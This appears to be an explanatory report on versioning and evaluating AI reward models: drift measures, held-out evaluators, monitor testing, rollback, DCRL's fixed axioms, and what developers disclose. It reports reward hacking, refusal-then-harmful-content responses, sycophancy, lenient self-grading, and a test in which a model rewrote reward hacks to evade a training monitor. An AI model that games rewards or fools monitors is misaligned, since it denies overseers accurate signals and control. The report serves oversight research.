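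Rescoring stored responses cannot predict what a policy will learn from a reward. Lee and colleagues built two rewards from the same judge, Jev, so any stored response would get the same verdict under both. One reward was Jev's estimated probability that the response was harmless. The other was 1 point if the probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise. They then measured the share of responses to harmful prompts that the judge confidently passed but another model identified as harmful. This share fell in all 11 runs with the probability reward, though only seven of the falls were statistically significant. With the all-or-nothing reward, it rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. A standard attack test would not have exposed the problem, because the attack success rate still fell from 28.7% to about 17%.

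*RADE* (2026), a paper on managing deployed AI systems, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of old cases and a fresh set of unfamiliar ones. It also proposes a simple measure of drift:

drift = P(old version's outcome ≠ new version's outcome)

An outcome might be answering a request, declining it or passing it to a person. Developers can use high values to choose which cases to inspect, but a high value doesn't show whether the change was good. The measure also misses changes to the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. For a reward model, developers could measure how often two versions prefer different responses. They would need to compare each version with both its predecessor and the last version people approved, because small changes could otherwise add up unnoticed.

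### Evaluators kept out of training

An independent evaluator can score the policy's newest responses, which a stored set doesn't contain. Lee and colleagues used two such evaluators, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, and never used their scores as rewards. In two runs, the researchers trained a policy with a different judge, WildGuard. The share of harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed changed little by Qwen3Guard's labels, but by gpt-oss-120b's labels it rose in both runs, in one of them from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of these responses began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer who relied on it alone would have missed most of them.

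Evaluators can also overstate a problem. Two people reviewed 200 responses from runs that used Jev as the reward. The final human verdict was "harmful" for only 13% of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. But the reviewers often disagreed with each other, so their verdicts are also imprecise. Using a stronger model as the evaluator may not help much. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged only one of the ten confidently passed responses that the human review had found harmful.

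An evaluator loses some independence whenever developers use its results to choose what to change. Suppose 20 reward versions are equally good and random error in the evaluation has a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring version will appear almost two points better than average by luck.

Anthropic tries to limit this effect by keeping three sets of data apart. It uses its monitors and audits as a final test and does not train against them. When they reveal a problem, developers build a separate, simpler test that recreates the problem and use it to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitors still influence training indirectly, since their results determine which problems the company works on.

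The company also tested its training monitor. A key part of it detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to rate them as severe problems. One of the hacks it missed was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grading model accepted it. When Claude Mythos Preview could read the monitor's reasoning and rewrite detectable hacks for up to ten rounds, about 40% of them fell below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against the monitor, but the result suggests what a policy could learn if a developer did train it that way.

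### Limits and human approval

Developers can reject changes that are too large or have too little evidence behind them. EvoRS, for example, uses a replay test. When Li and colleagues removed the rule that keeps the current scoring system if no revision improves on it, roleplay quality fell by 1.8 points.

Lee and colleagues rightly kept Jev's confidence threshold at 93% for the new version, because it still met their accuracy target. They had originally chosen the lowest threshold at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 test items. Repeating that procedure for the new version would have lowered the threshold to 86% because of just one or two items. Fewer responses would then have gone to the stronger judge, although Jev had hardly changed.

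A limit on each update does not limit the total change, as the 3% cuts show. Developers could also restrict how far any version may move from the one that people approved, but that would block large corrections unless people could approve exceptions. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch. It said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or poor reliability even if user tests looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test new versions early.

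These are commitments, and OpenAI has not published a test of how many problems they catch. They also apply to finished models, whereas a reward can change many times before launch. Cursor's system, which can release a new model every five hours, could produce more than 30 versions a week. With updates this frequent, people could approve limits and tests in advance and review only the changes that exceed a limit or fail a test. This would miss any gradual change that the tests don't measure.

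### Records and rollback

Liu and colleagues recommend saving each version of the reward model along with its rubrics, prompts, thresholds and rules for combining scores. They also advise tracking disagreement between verifiers. These records make rescoring possible and help developers find the update that introduced a problem. But even a complete record can't show that an update was sound, because the recorded data may have been poisoned.

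Storing copies of a reward model costs little, since fifty copies of a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, take up about 800 gigabytes. But a developer who uses a commercial judge over the internet can usually record only its version number and outputs, and cannot rescore anything with that version once the provider withdraws it.

If an update goes wrong, restoring the old reward model doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. If developers restore only the policy, it can learn the same thing again from the faulty reward. They may also need to remove training data that the faulty policy wrote. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o throughout ChatGPT. The goblin habit took more work, because OpenAI had to remove the reward signal and filter the affected words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit, so the company added an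 instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

Rolling back the reward model works best when one update caused the problem. If a safety penalty has shrunk over 46 updates, developers have to decide how far back to go and which useful corrections to give up.

### Does a fixed core keep its meaning?

Another approach is to fix the most important criteria and let the rest change. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DCRL*, divide a judge's criteria into three layers:

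- Axioms apply to every task and never change. The four examples put correctness above style, tie the score to the problem and the visible solution, forbid bias towards length, position or a particular model, and penalise invented assumptions.
- Theorems apply to one field, such as mathematics or programming, and change only when training moves to another.
- Corollaries are tactical rules that change throughout training.

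The judge begins as a copy of the policy. In each round, it scores the policy's responses using all three layers, and the policy trains on those scores. The judge then rewrites the corollaries based on recent results. Finally, the policy's new weights replace the judge's.

Sun and colleagues prove that the gap between the policy and the judge stays within a fixed limit:

gap ≤ 2Lδ

Here δ is the largest possible change to the corollaries in one round, and L measures how strongly such a change affects the judge. The gap is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. It is zero just after the judge receives the policy's weights, so only the new corollaries can increase it.

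The theorem does not limit the judge's error. If the policy comes to treat a false claim as true, copying its weights to the judge copies the mistake too, and the gap between the two models remains small. Both models can also move any distance from the original judge as long as they move together.

The axioms have the same weakness. Their wording stays fixed, but a different model interprets them after every round. An early judge might decide that a doubtful claim breaks the axiom against invented assumptions, while a later one accepts the claim as common knowledge. Anthropic found a related difference between its own models. Claude Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, and it was the first model to do so since Claude Opus 4.7. A rule against favouring a particular model could therefore have different effects under successive judges.

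Developers could test whether the axioms keep their meaning by writing a set of labelled examples for each one and having every version of the judge score them. Sun and colleagues instead measured how similar the policy's and judge's written outputs were, and two models that make the same mistakes can score well on that measure.

The method improved results on tasks with checkable answers. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with it solved 21.1% of olympiad mathematics problems within five attempts, while one trained with a fixed judge solved 14.3%. But the fixed judge had no written criteria, so the improvement could have come from the criteria, the new weights or both. All ten benchmarks had checkable answers, so it is unclear how well the axioms would work on questions of safety or taste.

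*EDIT* (2026), which trains a model to mark answers, instead uses a frozen earlier version of that model to compute part of the reward. This part depends on how the model's estimate of the right mark shifts as it reasons. Because the frozen version supplies those estimates, the policy cannot change the standard used to score it. The paper argues that this works because the trained policy stays close to the frozen version. If a longer run moved the policy further away, the frozen version could become unreliable, like any other fixed scorer.

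### What developers disclose

Developers have published detailed accounts of particular reward failures, but much less about how their rewards change from version to version. In describing training in its September 2026 system card, Anthropic says it aims for behaviour in line with its constitution, a public document about the values it wants Claude to have. The description does not identify the reward models or say when they changed. The April risk report gives more detail about changes to training tasks, but Anthropic removed some passages to protect intellectual property.

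In its two accounts, OpenAI named one signal it added and another it removed, but didn't give the weight of either. It also admitted that it had not announced the April 2025 update in advance, because it expected subtle effects, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to describe known limitations even for small updates. Users would then learn more about each released model, but not necessarily about the rewards used to train it.

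A published standard is easier to examine than a rubric that changes automatically. In *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anyone can compare the old and new texts and dispute the reasons, but DCRL's corollaries can change in every round without a person reading them.

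But publishing the standard does not show how a reward model applies it. Explanations leave more room for interpretation than short rules do, so two reward models using the same constitution could score the same response differently. Developers could show such differences by publishing each version's scores on a fixed set of cases, without releasing weights or training data. They would have to keep the cases private, or later models might train on them.
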